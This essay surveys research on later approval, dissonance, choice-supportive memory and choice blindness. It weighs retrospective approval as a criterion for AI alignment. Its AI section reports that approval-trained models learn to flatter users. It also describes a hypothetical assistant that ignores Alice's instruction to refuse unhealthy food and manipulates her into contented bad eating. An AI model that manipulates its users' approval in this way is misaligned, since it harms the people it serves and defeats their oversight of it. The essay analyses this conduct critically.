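# Choice-supportive rationalization and later approval of whatever happened

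## What later approval is and two ways to read it

Later approval is a favourable judgement of an outcome or decision, made after the fact. Parents count on it when they overrule a child, as doctors sometimes do when they overrule a patient. Some writers on public policy and on artificial intelligence (AI) include it in their definition of a good result. How much it proves is disputed. People often come to approve of what they chose and of what others imposed on them. They may do so because it was good, or because it is now part of their lives.

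A child complains about her piano lessons every week, her parents send her anyway, and at thirty she is glad they did. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) uses this example and similar ones, such as the exam classes that a teenager resents until a good college admits her. The pianist's gladness could show that the lessons were good for her, or only that she has become a person who plays the piano and that such people tend to be pleased they learned.

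A person can approve of an outcome without approving of the decision that led to it. Howard imagines a parent who takes a child's modest college fund to the slot machines and quadruples it. The child can be happy about the money and still think the bet was indefensible.

### The tracking reading and the acceptance reading

On the tracking reading, later approval is evidence of an outcome's value because the judge now knows more. An eight-year-old doesn't know what it is like to play well. At thirty she does, and she also knows what she gave up by spending her afternoons at lessons. If her judgments at the two ages disagree, it seems perverse to trust the earlier one, which was a guess.

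Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, states the principle this thought seems to need. If a person reasonably expects that she will later prefer something, that the later preference will itself be reasonable, and that she will by then be no worse placed to know or weigh the facts, she should prefer it now. The principle is modeled on a similar one about belief. If I expect to be 80% confident of rain tomorrow morning, on evidence at least as good as today's, I should arguably be 80% confident already, since my later self is in effect an expert. In Harman's example, a person choosing between seeing a film and working on an unfinished paper one evening foresees that she will be glad to have worked on the paper, and concludes that she should. The principle does not cover gladness that comes from misleading evidence or from a drug that warps perception.

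The tracking reading is also morally attractive. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Howard quotes, described parental authority as a wager that children will later recognise the wisdom of the restrictions. A parent who makes that wager has to answer to the child's eventual opinion, which is some protection against parents who merely think they know best. Relying on that opinion also helps where people disagree about what is best, as with home schooling.

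On the acceptance reading, later approval mostly shows that people have come to terms with what happened. The woman who judges the piano lessons is partly a product of them. If her parents had paid for football instead, she would have a footballer's friends and tastes, and would probably thank them for the football. Her extra experience is real, but it covers only one path, which also formed the standards she judges it by.

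Two of Howard's cases make the point harder to dismiss. One comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined a psychiatrist considering shock therapy that will make a patient give up a philosophical belief. Afterwards the patient will sincerely endorse both her new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought this endorsement irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist may go ahead. The psychiatrist can defend the treatment by saying that the patient will be glad of it, but his only explanation for her gladness is that he treated her. In the other case, from a story by the journalist A. J. Liebling, an old circus clown on Paris television blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically.

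Howard thinks Rawls moved too fast, because every value a person holds has some cause, including upbringing, and a patient who can give independent reasons for her new view is in a different position from one who simply had it implanted by someone else. I think this is right as far as it goes, but it defends the piano lessons more easily than the clown, who may well have reasons to offer.

The acceptance reading also does not require the later judge to be confused. Harman argues that someone who has since grown attached to particular people can reasonably prefer how things went, even while admitting that the alternative would have been better. The attachment did not exist before the decision was made, so it could not have been a reason then.

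### What can change after the event

Psychologists have names for several ways that approval of an outcome can grow without the outcome improving. Suppose someone hesitates between two cars and buys the red one.

In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when they hold conflicting thoughts, and may reduce it by changing a belief or preference. The buyer knows that she chose the red car and that the blue one used less fuel. She can ease the conflict by deciding that the red car is better overall than she had thought. Her rating of the car has then changed, but she still remembers the fuel figures correctly.

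Choice-supportive memory is misremembering the options in ways that favour the one chosen. Here the buyer comes to remember the red car as using less fuel. Looking at the old brochure would correct her memory.

An adaptive preference is one that has changed to fit what is available. The philosopher Jon Elster explored the idea through the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and calls them sour. If the blue car sold out and the buyer stopped caring about fuel, her *wants* would have changed. "Sour grapes" means thinking less of what one cannot have, and its counterpart, "sweet lemons", means thinking more of what one is stuck with.

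Rationalization means giving respectable reasons, after the fact, for a choice or an outcome that had other causes. It can accompany any of these changes. For example, the buyer who liked the colour may cite resale value as the reason and sincerely believe it.

### Value plus shift

A small model helps to show when such changes matter. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration and come from no study. Suppose that

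later approval = value + acceptance shift,

where the acceptance shift is the part of later approval that comes from the outcome having happened and not from its value. Outcome A is worth 6 and outcome B is worth 4. Whichever happens, people warm to it by 2 points. An outcome counts as acceptable if it reaches 5.

| Outcome | Value | Acceptance shift | Later approval | Passes on value? | Passes on later approval? |
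|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | No | Yes |

B passes when it should have failed, but A still scores 2 points more than B, as it did before the shift. An equal shift therefore makes the pass mark unreliable without affecting comparisons. Anyone who knew the size of the shift could correct for it by raising the pass mark to 7. Unequal shifts are worse because they can also reverse the ranking, and an AI system that influences its own judges can produce them.

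Measuring a shift in people's judgment requires something unchanged that they judge both times. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a related case, in which people rated AI-generated ideas in two waves. The second wave's ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the raters had also scored one unchanged control idea both times. When the researchers subtracted each rater's change on the control idea, the gain disappeared. The adjusted difference was −0.156, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.766 to 0.454. The interval still includes a gain of 0.29, so the result undermines the apparent improvement without proving that there was none. The study also measured ordinary drift in the raters' standards over time, not acceptance of something that had happened to them. People looking back on a childhood or a career usually have no control item for comparison.

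There is a further catch in the comparison that survives. It sets the rating of A, from people who got A, against the rating of B, from people who got B. A single person who says she is glad normally makes a different comparison. In Harman's usage, to be glad is to prefer what actually happened to what would have happened otherwise, and only what happened has received the shift. Raise the shift to 3. If A happens, the person puts A at 9 and the missed B at 4. If B happens, she puts B at 7 and the missed A at 6. She is glad either way, although A is better. This occurs whenever the shift is larger than the difference in value. (With the original shift of 2, a person who got B would be exactly indifferent.)

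### The opposite-outcome test

The opposite-outcome test is whether people would also have approved if the opposite had happened. If so, their approval does not distinguish between the two outcomes.

*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives an example in its discussion of nudges, which are policies that steer people's choices without forbidding any option. An automatic rule enrols Mary in Bronze, a cheap health plan with thin coverage, and she prefers it to Gold, which costs more and covers more. If the rule had enrolled her in Gold, she would have preferred Gold. Her approval would be sincere in either case, so a policymaker can't use it to decide which plan to make the default.

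Edna, a professor in the same paper, thinks that joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but has never got round to it. When the university starts enrolling staff automatically, she is very glad. Without the change she would presumably still be embarrassed about the delay, so her approval does depend on which outcome occurred. But her later gladness confirms that the policy gave her what she already wanted, and one could have learned most of that by asking her the year before. Later approval is needed most where people had no earlier view or opposed the outcome, and in those cases an acceptance shift is hardest to rule out.

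Failing the test does not show that two outcomes are equally good. In one of Sunstein's examples, Jonathan liked to talk on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off, and he now cannot imagine why anyone would do it. Without the warnings, he would probably have kept doing it and approved of it. The case against phoning while driving rests on the danger, and Jonathan's opinion adds little to it. For cases like Mary's, Sunstein likewise falls back on direct inquiry into people's welfare, or on what informed people pick when they have to choose actively.

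Harman also argues that you can choose wrongly even if you will be glad whichever option you choose. A fourteen-year-old considering whether to conceive can predict that she will love the child she has now, or a different child if she waits until her twenties, but that doesn't make it reasonable to conceive at fourteen.

Harman and Howard disagree about how much gladness can still show after this test. For Harman, gladness is typically a sign that an act was for the best, and one needs a specific reason, such as foreseeable attachment, to set it aside. Howard argues that even for an act as ordinary as spending an evening working on a paper, the prediction of gladness means nothing until one compares it with the alternative. Working on the paper is better than watching a bad film, but if the alternative is dinner with an old friend, one would be glad of either. On her view, future attitudes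 can help to justify a decision only when one considers them across all the relevant possible futures. I think Howard's rule is safer for anyone judging from outside. Harman's film example is persuasive because the reader assumes, without being told, that one would have regretted watching the film.

Someone facing a choice can sometimes ask people who have already taken one of the paths. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, defends a woman's reliance on such testimony when she decides whether to become a mother. Harman also considers the objection that parents will report being glad their children exist, when the question was whether parenthood is worth choosing. Asking only people who took one path is only half of the test. The closest thing to a full test is to compare people who received different outcomes through chance or a rule.

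### Defining failure as what people would later disapprove of

A later-approval criterion is a rule that counts an outcome as good, or as no failure, if the people affected would approve of it afterwards. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler say nudges should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves", which can work as such a rule. The phrase does not specify when choosers make that judgment. Sugden (2017), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, complains that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of it, and that using either one consistently would have made their case less persuasive. Sunstein concedes that the "as judged by themselves" standard may not single out one policy when the nudge itself creates the preference. He still values it as a filter because it rules out nudges that people dislike afterwards.

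In AI, the idea addresses a difficulty related to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. If a call centre rewards short calls, staff will hang up on difficult customers. That failure is easy to identify because everyone knows the real goal was to help the customers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, uses human approval as its measure. People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one, developers train a second model to predict those picks, and they then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) notes that models trained this way can learn to agree with users even when the users need correcting.

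It is hard to say what real goal approval has diverged from, because nobody can write down everything people value, and some doubt that a complete and fixed list exists. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic intends for its AI models, disclaims any fixed set of "correct" values and warns that parts of the company's current thinking may later look deeply wrong. Someone who cannot fully state the goal still needs a way to say that an AI system has failed. One answer is that it has failed if people would disapprove of the result once they had seen it. This test doesn't require stating the objective in advance, and it leaves room for people to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the intuition in its favour, which is that people generally refine their wants and evaluations over time, so the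 best evaluation is a retrospective one.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a current version of later approval, which it calls "reflective endorsement". This standard judges all of a person's interactions with an AI system by the preferences the person has at the end, and it allows a set amount of retrospective dissatisfaction. The paper acknowledges that the details, including how to elicit the final judgement, involve moral commitments.

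In the model above, this kind of rule is a pass mark, which even an equal shift makes unreliable. Hindsight can also shift judgment the other way. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that if nobody has fixed the intention beforehand, people can later call almost any harmful result "unintended" and so count it as proof that the system was misaligned. The paper contrasts this with negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time.

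*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* proposes one remedy, which is to judge a business plan or a clinical recommendation by measures registered in advance, such as whether the business survives or the patient recovers. This works where people can agree on the measure, which is less likely when judging a whole life or a society. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests another remedy, in which an AI follows a later preference that reflects fuller deliberation and perhaps ignores one that does not. The paper acknowledges that this requires knowing why the preference changed.

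Often it is hard to know why a person came to approve or, worse, the AI system caused the approval. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries raises that satisfaction more than urging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied. She would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction, but the assistant has not failed if it is judged by her later approval.

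## Rating things again after choosing between them

An acceptance shift is easiest to measure when little is at stake. An experimenter can ask someone what she thinks of two posters, let her pick one, and ask again a few minutes later, but can't do the same with her childhood. Psychologists have run experiments like the poster one since the 1950s, and for about fifty years a statistical mistake led them to overestimate the shift.

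### Brehm's free-choice experiment

Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment in 1956. Participants first rate or rank a set of goods, such as household appliances. The experimenter then offers each participant a choice between two goods that the participant rated or ranked close together. Finally, participants rate or rank the whole set again.

When people rate two items again after choosing between them, they tend to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this "spreading" and measure it by adding the rise to the fall. If someone rates both a toaster and a kettle 6, picks the toaster, and later rates the toaster 7 and the kettle 5, the spread is 2.

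Psychologists often cite this result as the first experimental test of Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, liking the toaster more and the kettle less eases the discomfort of having passed up the kettle's good points. The theory also predicts more spreading after a hard choice than after an easy one, because a person who picks something she loves over something she dislikes feels little of this discomfort. Experiments found this difference. Later researchers also reported spreading in patients with amnesia, young children and monkeys.

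### Spreading when nobody changes their mind

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen objected that the experiment would produce spreading even if choosing did not change anyone's preferences. They made only three mild assumptions: people's ratings reflect what they like, their choices do too, and the ratings are not perfectly accurate.

Suppose a student's true liking is 7 for a Monet print and 5 for a Kandinsky, and that it never changes. Each of her ratings is off by one point, up or down at random. In the first round she underrates the Monet and overrates the Kandinsky, so both get a 6. The experimenter sees a tie and offers her the pair. She takes the Monet, which she likes more. In the second round the Monet gets either 6 or 8 and the Kandinsky either 4 or 6, so on average they get 7 and 5. The average spread is 2, although her liking for the prints has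 not changed.

The problem is that her choice determines which print's rise is counted. If she chose by tossing a coin, she would get the Kandinsky half the time. The spread would average −2 in those cases, cancelling out the spread when she got the Monet. But people mostly choose what they like, and if she picks the Monet three times out of four, the average spread is still 1.

Comparing choosers with people who rated everything twice but never chose does not remove the problem. Researchers measured how much the lead of the initially higher-rated item grew, and they excluded choosers who had picked the lower-rated item, typically about a quarter of them. Those choosers were the most likely to reverse their first ratings in the second round. The comparison group included similar people, but researchers could not identify and exclude them because nobody in that group had chosen.

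Chen and Risen find the same mistake in an experiment that Egan, Santos and Bloom ran in 2007 with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. A child who liked three stickers equally chose between two of them, A and B. If she took A, the experimenter then offered her B or the third sticker, C. Children took B only 37% of the time, compared with 53% when the experimenter had given them A instead of letting them choose. Rejecting B appeared to make them like it less.

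But suppose each child had a slight order of preference that the first ratings missed. Three orders fit a choice of A over B: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. C ranks above B in two of them. Children whose tastes never changed would therefore choose B about a third of the time, which is close to 37%.

### Making the choice after both rankings

To separate the effect of choosing from what the choice reveals about existing preferences, Chen and Risen asked a control group to make the same choice after the second ranking. Choosing could not have caused any spreading between this group's two rankings, because the group had not yet chosen.

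Eighty University of Chicago students ranked fifteen postcard-sized art prints twice. Each student also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half of them between the two rankings and half afterwards. A second study repeated the procedure with 100 students. The stakes were higher because these students knew they would get the print they chose, whereas students in the first study made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the posters they picked.

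| Study | Spread, choice between rankings | Spread, choice after both rankings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (80 students) | 2.20 ranks | 1.75 ranks | 0.45 |
| Second (100 students) | 1.94 ranks | 0.94 ranks | 1.00 |

In both studies, the control group showed clear spreading before it had chosen anything. In the first study, the difference between the groups could easily have arisen by chance. In the second, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

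The first study casts particular doubt on the older literature. When Chen and Risen analysed its data in the traditional way, dropping the choosers who took their ninth-ranked print and keeping the whole control group, they got a significant result (p = 0.046). Earlier researchers would have published this as evidence of dissonance reduction. Yet the second ranking contradicted the choice for 13% of the students who had already chosen and for 10% of those who had not, so having just made the choice did not make people more consistent with it.

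Chen and Risen considered whether the control group had been justifying its first ranking. Someone doing that should push the seventh-ranked print further up, but students who went on to choose the ninth-ranked print moved the two prints the opposite way.

### An error in the proof

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that unchanging preferences must produce positive spreading, however far apart the first ratings are. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong because it assumes that if a person first rates one item two points above another, the average gap in the second round will also be two points. An unusually large first gap is often partly due to chance, so the second gap tends to be smaller.

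The student with the inaccurate ratings can illustrate this too. Suppose her true likings for any two prints never differ by more than 2 points. If she gives the Monet 8 and the Kandinsky 4, both ratings must be wrong, in opposite directions, and next time they will average 7 and 5. She takes the Monet, and its lead shrinks from 4 points to 2. The spread is −2, though again she hasn't changed her mind.

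Alós-Ferrer and Shi built a model that meets all of Chen and Risen's assumptions but produces negative spreading. They proved that the original claim holds when the two items' first ratings are equal, given one further mild assumption. They conclude that the free-choice experiment is flawed but that the older results remain informative, since a bias that can be positive or negative would not explain why studies repeatedly found positive spreading.

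This defence is weaker than it sounds, because researchers testing dissonance theory deliberately offered people close pairs to make the choices hard, and the bias tends to be positive for close pairs. Chen and Risen's control groups also demonstrated the bias in their own design, without relying on a theorem. Those students started with prints two ranks apart and showed positive spreading before they chose.

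Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, had already demonstrated the bias by simulation. They gave imaginary participants fixed preferences for 80 items, added random noise to each round of ratings, and had the participants usually, but not always, choose the item they truly preferred. Over 10,000 runs, the ratings of items that started out equal spread apart, while the gap between items that started far apart barely changed. Psychologists had taken this same difference between hard and easy choices as support for Festinger.

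### How much of the effect survives

Several research groups have since looked for an effect of choosing that this bias cannot explain. The neatest method is to make the choice meaningless without telling the participants. In a 2010 experiment by Sharot and colleagues, which Izuma and Murayama describe, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen had shown only strings of nonsense letters, so their choices could not reveal any existing preference. They still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they thought they had picked. When a computer made the choice at random, the ratings did not change.

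Alós-Ferrer and colleagues instead started with two items that a person had rated equally, and never asked the person to choose between them. They paired one with something the person liked more, so that it would probably lose, and the other with something the person liked less, so that it would probably win. Afterwards, the likely winner's rating had risen relative to the likely loser's. Izuma and Murayama point out that the main analysis dropped all four items whenever either choice went the unexpected way, which reintroduces some of the old bias. But the effect remained in a further analysis that kept every item.

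Izuma and Murayama combined four results from studies that had dealt with the problem properly, including both of Chen and Risen's. They found a Cohen's d of 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. Cohen's d is the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In an earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies, most of which had not corrected for the problem, d was 0.61.

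A larger meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants in total, all using designs meant to exclude the bias. They estimated an effect of d = 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no evidence that unpublished failures had inflated this estimate, one of Alós-Ferrer and Shi's worries about the older work.

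This is the best single estimate, and it should settle whether the effect exists. The effect's exact size is less certain, because a meta-analysis is affected by any bias left in the corrected designs, and Izuma and Murayama showed that some corrections work better than others. Even so, the whole interval lies below 0.61.

It is much less clear whether the shift lasts. Sharot and colleagues asked people to rate holiday destinations before and after choosing between them, and again about three years later, and reported that the change was still there. As a control, they used choices that the same people made at the end of the three years. Izuma and Murayama doubt that this control works, since choices made three years apart may not be equally noisy, and noise affects the size of the bias. They add that the paper reported a significant difference from the control right after the choice but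 not three years later. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence on what people think of their lives decades later.

### The essay experiment in 39 laboratories

Dissonance theory has always rested on more than Brehm's experiment. Its most popular test is the induced-compliance experiment, in which students write in favour of something they oppose. A student who feels free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what she wrote. According to the theory, she should therefore feel more dissonance, and move further towards the essay's position, than a student who was following instructions. Chen and Risen's objection does not apply as long as nearly everyone agrees to write, because the researchers do not need to sort people by what they chose.

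Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated this experiment in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruiting 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 study by Croyle and Cooper that had ten people in each condition and found a very large effect (d = 2.40). The researchers fixed their main analyses in advance, and independent experts reviewed the design before any data came in.

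At most universities the topic was a rise in tuition fees. One group had to list arguments for the rise, and the experimenter told them to begin. A second group had the same task, but the experimenter reminded them that taking part was completely up to them, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. The third group was equally free to refuse but wrote about other matters a university committee might look into. All three groups then rated their support for the fee rise from 1 to 9.

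Students who felt free to refuse rated the fee rise 2.60 on average, and students under instruction rated it 2.66. The difference is negligible and in the direction opposite to the one the theory predicts (d = −0.03, interval −0.10 to 0.04). The reminder had worked, since the free group reported feeling much freer to decline. Students who had written about other matters rated the fee rise 2.14, so arguing for it did make people a little less hostile to it (d = 0.26).

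Festinger originally emphasised inconsistency and gave choice no special role, so one could read this last result as support for him. Students who argued against their own view also reported feeling more conflicted than the others. But among those who freely chose to write such essays, the more uncomfortable ones were less favourable to the fee rise afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort pushes people towards acceptance. Vaidis and colleagues also allow for a more ordinary explanation, that people who spend several minutes thinking of reasons for a policy partly persuade themselves.

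Other dissonance researchers objected. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that the students instructed to write the essay still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so perhaps they felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied for the replication team that nine earlier studies, whose authors had counted the results as support for the theory, had reported even more perceived freedom in the same condition. Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer to refuse the essay had shifted further in favour of the fee rise. Sleegers and colleagues replied that strong opponents of the rise may have felt more pressure and also been harder to persuade.

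In the replication team's view, the failure shows that the effect of free choice on attitudes does not appear reliably, even when experts approve the design and thousands of people take part. The team does not claim to have disproved dissonance theory, since it tested only one procedure. It also searched for earlier essay experiments and found a median of 13.5 people per condition. Detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology takes about 86 per condition, and no earlier study on its list had that many. Sleegers and colleagues argue that if the effect depends on special conditions, the theory ought to specify them in advance. Otherwise its defenders can always say that people reduced their dissonance in some way that nobody measured.

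Choosing does seem to change how much people like things, though by less than the textbooks implied. But the largest test of dissonance theory's other main experiment found no effect of choice. A shift in liking after a choice also doesn't prove that discomfort caused it. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the shift without discomfort. It holds that people learn what they like partly by noticing what they choose.

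### Could the shift be a kind of learning?

Bem's idea allows a more favourable view of rationalization. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, accepts that people invent beliefs and desires that would have made their behaviour sensible, and then adopt them. He calls this a useful fiction and argues that it often helps people, because the habits, instincts and social norms that influence their behaviour can contain information they have never put into words. Someone who always takes the longer road home may decide that she does it because the road is safer. She never reasoned that way, but if a few near misses on the short road formed the habit, her invented reason is true, and it will help her when she has to plan a different route.

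If he is right, some of what looks like acceptance is tracking. The student with the two prints, for example, rated both 6 when her true likings were 7 and 5. If choosing the Monet teaches her that she prefers it, and she revises her ratings to match, the new ratings are more accurate. Chen and Risen name learning as one possible source of the extra spreading in their second study. Spread alone is not enough to distinguish learning from self-justification, because both push the ratings in the same direction. A better test would be whether ratings made after the choice are better than earlier ones at predicting something else, such as which print is still on the student's wall a year later.

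The meaningless choices between holiday destinations are a harder case for Cushman. The nonsense letters gave people's habits and instincts no basis for choosing, so the choices held no information about the destinations, yet people still raised their ratings of the ones they believed they had chosen. Cushman could fairly reply that a generally sound way of learning can still go wrong when an experimenter deceives people about what they did. That would defend rationalization as a habit of mind, but it would not make the higher ratings evidence about the destinations. The experiment comes close to running the opposite-outcome test, since participants would presumably have raised their rating of whichever destination they believed they had picked.

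The fee essays fall somewhere in between. The students argued for higher fees because an experimenter asked them to, so the essays could not reveal a hidden wish for higher fees. The students may still have thought of good arguments that were new to them. But the experimenter asked for arguments on only one side, and a student who had to argue for lower fees would have thought of different ones.

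### The size of the shift

In Chen and Risen's second study, an effect of d = 0.40 would equal roughly one rank, since the standard deviation of the spread between students was about 2.6 ranks. This is the combined movement of two prints in a list of fifteen, as if the chosen one rose half a place and the rejected one fell half a place. The study's estimate, after subtracting the control group's spread, was also one rank.

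A shift of one rank matters only for close decisions. A student who truly prefers one print to another by less than one place would, on average, end up happier with whichever she took. If the prints were five places apart and she took the one she liked less, the shift would be far too small to stop her wanting the other.

These figures describe students judging posters in a single session, before they had taken either one home.

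## Remembering the chosen option as better than it was

The students who ranked art prints twice could look at every print both times. Someone who judges a flat five years after renting it usually can't revisit the one she turned down, so she has to compare her home with a memory of the other flat. Experiments on memory for past choices suggest that people making such comparisons tend to favour whichever option they believe they picked.

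### Two roommates and a memory test

Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked students to imagine choosing between two job candidates, two blind dates or two roommates. Each description mixed good and bad features. One roommate, from England, was rarely in a bad mood but often got drunk enough at parties to pass out. The other, from California, would happily lend you a car but had poor table manners.

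The students then worked on unrelated questionnaires, for five minutes in some groups and about 45 in others. Afterwards they saw a shuffled list of features. Most came from the two descriptions, but a few, such as snoring at night, came from neither. The students had to say whether each feature belonged to the first option, belonged to the second, or was new.

The researchers measured how far each student's answers leaned towards one option, A, over the other, B:

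lean towards A = (share of good features given to A + share of bad features given to B) − (share of bad features given to A + share of good features given to B).

They rescaled this figure to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each scenario, and reversed its sign for students who had chosen B. A positive average means that people's memories favoured their own choices. The average would not rise if everyone remembered one roommate kindly, including the students who had turned that roommate down.

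| Task | Students | Delay | All features | Good features | Bad features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a job candidate | 142 | 5 min | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Choose a blind date | 75 | about 45 min | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| Choose a roommate | 77 | about 45 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Choose a roommate | 172 | 5 min | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Reject a roommate | 207 | 5 min | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

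All five overall scores were statistically significant. The bias came mainly from good features, perhaps because students remembered the bad ones better and so had less need to guess. Of the job candidates' features they recognised, students matched 95% of the bad ones to the right candidate, but only 82% of the good ones.

Most of the answers were right, and the bias was modest. But a few mistakes can matter in a close comparison, because moving one good feature from one option to the other changes the difference between them by two. Suppose two flats have five good features each, and the tenant wrongly remembers that the sunny kitchen was in the flat she rents. She now remembers six good features in her flat and four in the other.

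In three of the five groups, students also favoured their choice when they assigned features that had appeared in neither description. They can't have paid special attention to those features while choosing, so at least part of the bias must arise during the memory test. Mather and colleagues suggest that students use their choice as a clue. A student who is unsure which roommate had a good feature reasons, perhaps without noticing, that she picked the better roommate, so the feature probably belonged to the one she picked.

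### Four kinds of error

Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017) reviewed experiments of this kind in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* and sorted the errors into four types. The examples below, adapted from theirs, are about someone who has bought one of two houses.

| Error | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | The other house had the lovely view, but she remembers it as belonging to hers | Good, from recognition tests |
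| Fact distortion | Her house is 1 km from work, but she remembers the listing as saying 500 m | Few studies |
| False memory | She remembers reading that her house was well insulated, but no one mentioned insulation | Meagre and indirect |
| Selective forgetting | She remembers that her house was near work and forgets the leaking roof | Weak |

Every reviewed study that tested for choice-supportive misattribution found it. Nearly all of them used recognition tests, in which people see a feature and say which option it belonged to. Outside the laboratory, people more often have to recall the features unprompted, and few studies have tested for misattribution in that kind of recall.

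Two sets of experiments found fact distortion, but the researchers disagree about when it starts. In one set, people who were leaning towards an apartment but hadn't yet chosen took in new facts about it as better than they were. In the other, people could see the facts while deciding, so the researchers argue that the distortion came later.

The evidence for false memory consists largely of answers about new features, like those in the roommate test. A student who says that her chosen roommate was "easy to get along with", a feature from neither description, may be guessing rather than remembering. On selective forgetting, Mather and colleagues found that students in some scenarios recognised more of the chosen option's good features than of the rejected one's, but they found no such pattern for bad features. Another team asked people to recall what they could about travel packages or hospitals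 and found no bias towards the chosen one. Helin (2022), in *Decision-making and Memory*, found that making a moral decision about a story did not affect how much of it people remembered after a day or a month. This leaves open whether their memories favour one side.

### Believing that one chose

As in Brehm's free-choice experiment, the students in the roommate experiment sorted themselves into groups by choosing. Students who picked the Californian probably already liked the Californian more, and that liking could have biased their memories even if they had made no choice.

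In a 2003 follow-up, which Lind and colleagues describe, Mather, Shafir and Johnson let some students choose between houses, roommates and cars, and assigned options to others. After 45 minutes, the choosers' memories favoured their options, but the other students' memories did not favour theirs. Having an option is therefore not enough to produce the bias. Unlike students who were assigned an option, choosers usually liked theirs beforehand and believe that someone selected it for being better.

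Henkel and Mather (2007) compared these two explanations in *Memory attributions for choices*. In their first experiment, 80 students made five choices and took a memory test two days later. Fifty of them misremembered at least one choice, and their memories of those choices favoured the option they wrongly thought they had picked. But the favourable memories could have caused the mistakes, since a student who vividly recalls a car's faults may conclude that she must have rejected it.

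In the second experiment, the researchers manipulated which options students believed they had chosen. A week after the choices, each student received a test sheet with her supposed choices already circled. Of the four circles used in the analysis, two were correct and two were false. Among the 48 students who showed no sign of doubting the reminders, the bias score was 0.47 after a true reminder and 0.50 after a false one. Prior liking cannot explain the bias after false reminders, because the students' memories then favoured options they had rejected.

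The students also rated memories that favored the supposed choice as more vivid than memories that did not, even for features that neither description had contained. A person therefore can't judge whether such a memory is accurate by how clear it seems.

If belief is what matters, the bias should also appear when someone else makes the choice for a good reason. Benney and Henkel (2006), in *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, tested this with three groups. One group chose freely. The researchers told the second group that its options were assigned at random, and led the third to believe that a personality profile had been used to select options in each person's best interest. The everyday choices included restaurants and chewing gum, and the memory test came half an hour later. According to Lind and colleagues, the best-interest group's memories favoured the options it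 had received about as much as the free choosers' did. The memories of people who thought their options were random slightly favoured the options they had *not* received.

This makes the bias look more like a reasonable guess than wishful thinking. If you chose carefully, or someone who knew you well chose for you, your option probably did have more good features, so when you can't remember which option had a good feature, it makes sense to guess yours. A wish to avoid regret may still strengthen the bias. The guess becomes a problem when you later treat it as evidence. Someone who believes she chose her flat well remembers it as better than it was, then cites the good points she remembers to show that she chose well.

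### Getting the face one rejected

A false belief about a choice can also change what people want. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had picked it. People often explained a choice they had not made. They noticed about a third of the swaps, counting cases where they said only at the end that something had seemed odd. Researchers use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice a swap. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that others have found it in many settings, including consumer preferences and moral decisions.

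Everyone then chose again from the same pairs, this time with no swaps. People picked the same face as before in 93.3% of ordinary cases but in only 56.6% of cases where the faces had been swapped. When they had missed the swap, they stuck to their original choice only 43.8% of the time, so they usually chose the face they had first turned down. The 56.6% figure is safer to use because people who barely preferred one face may also have been the least likely to notice the swap.

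The change also appeared when people rated the faces individually at the end. Rejected faces averaged 5.2 out of 10 if the experimenter had passed them off as the person's choice, and 4.6 if not. Ratings of the faces people had originally chosen did not fall significantly.

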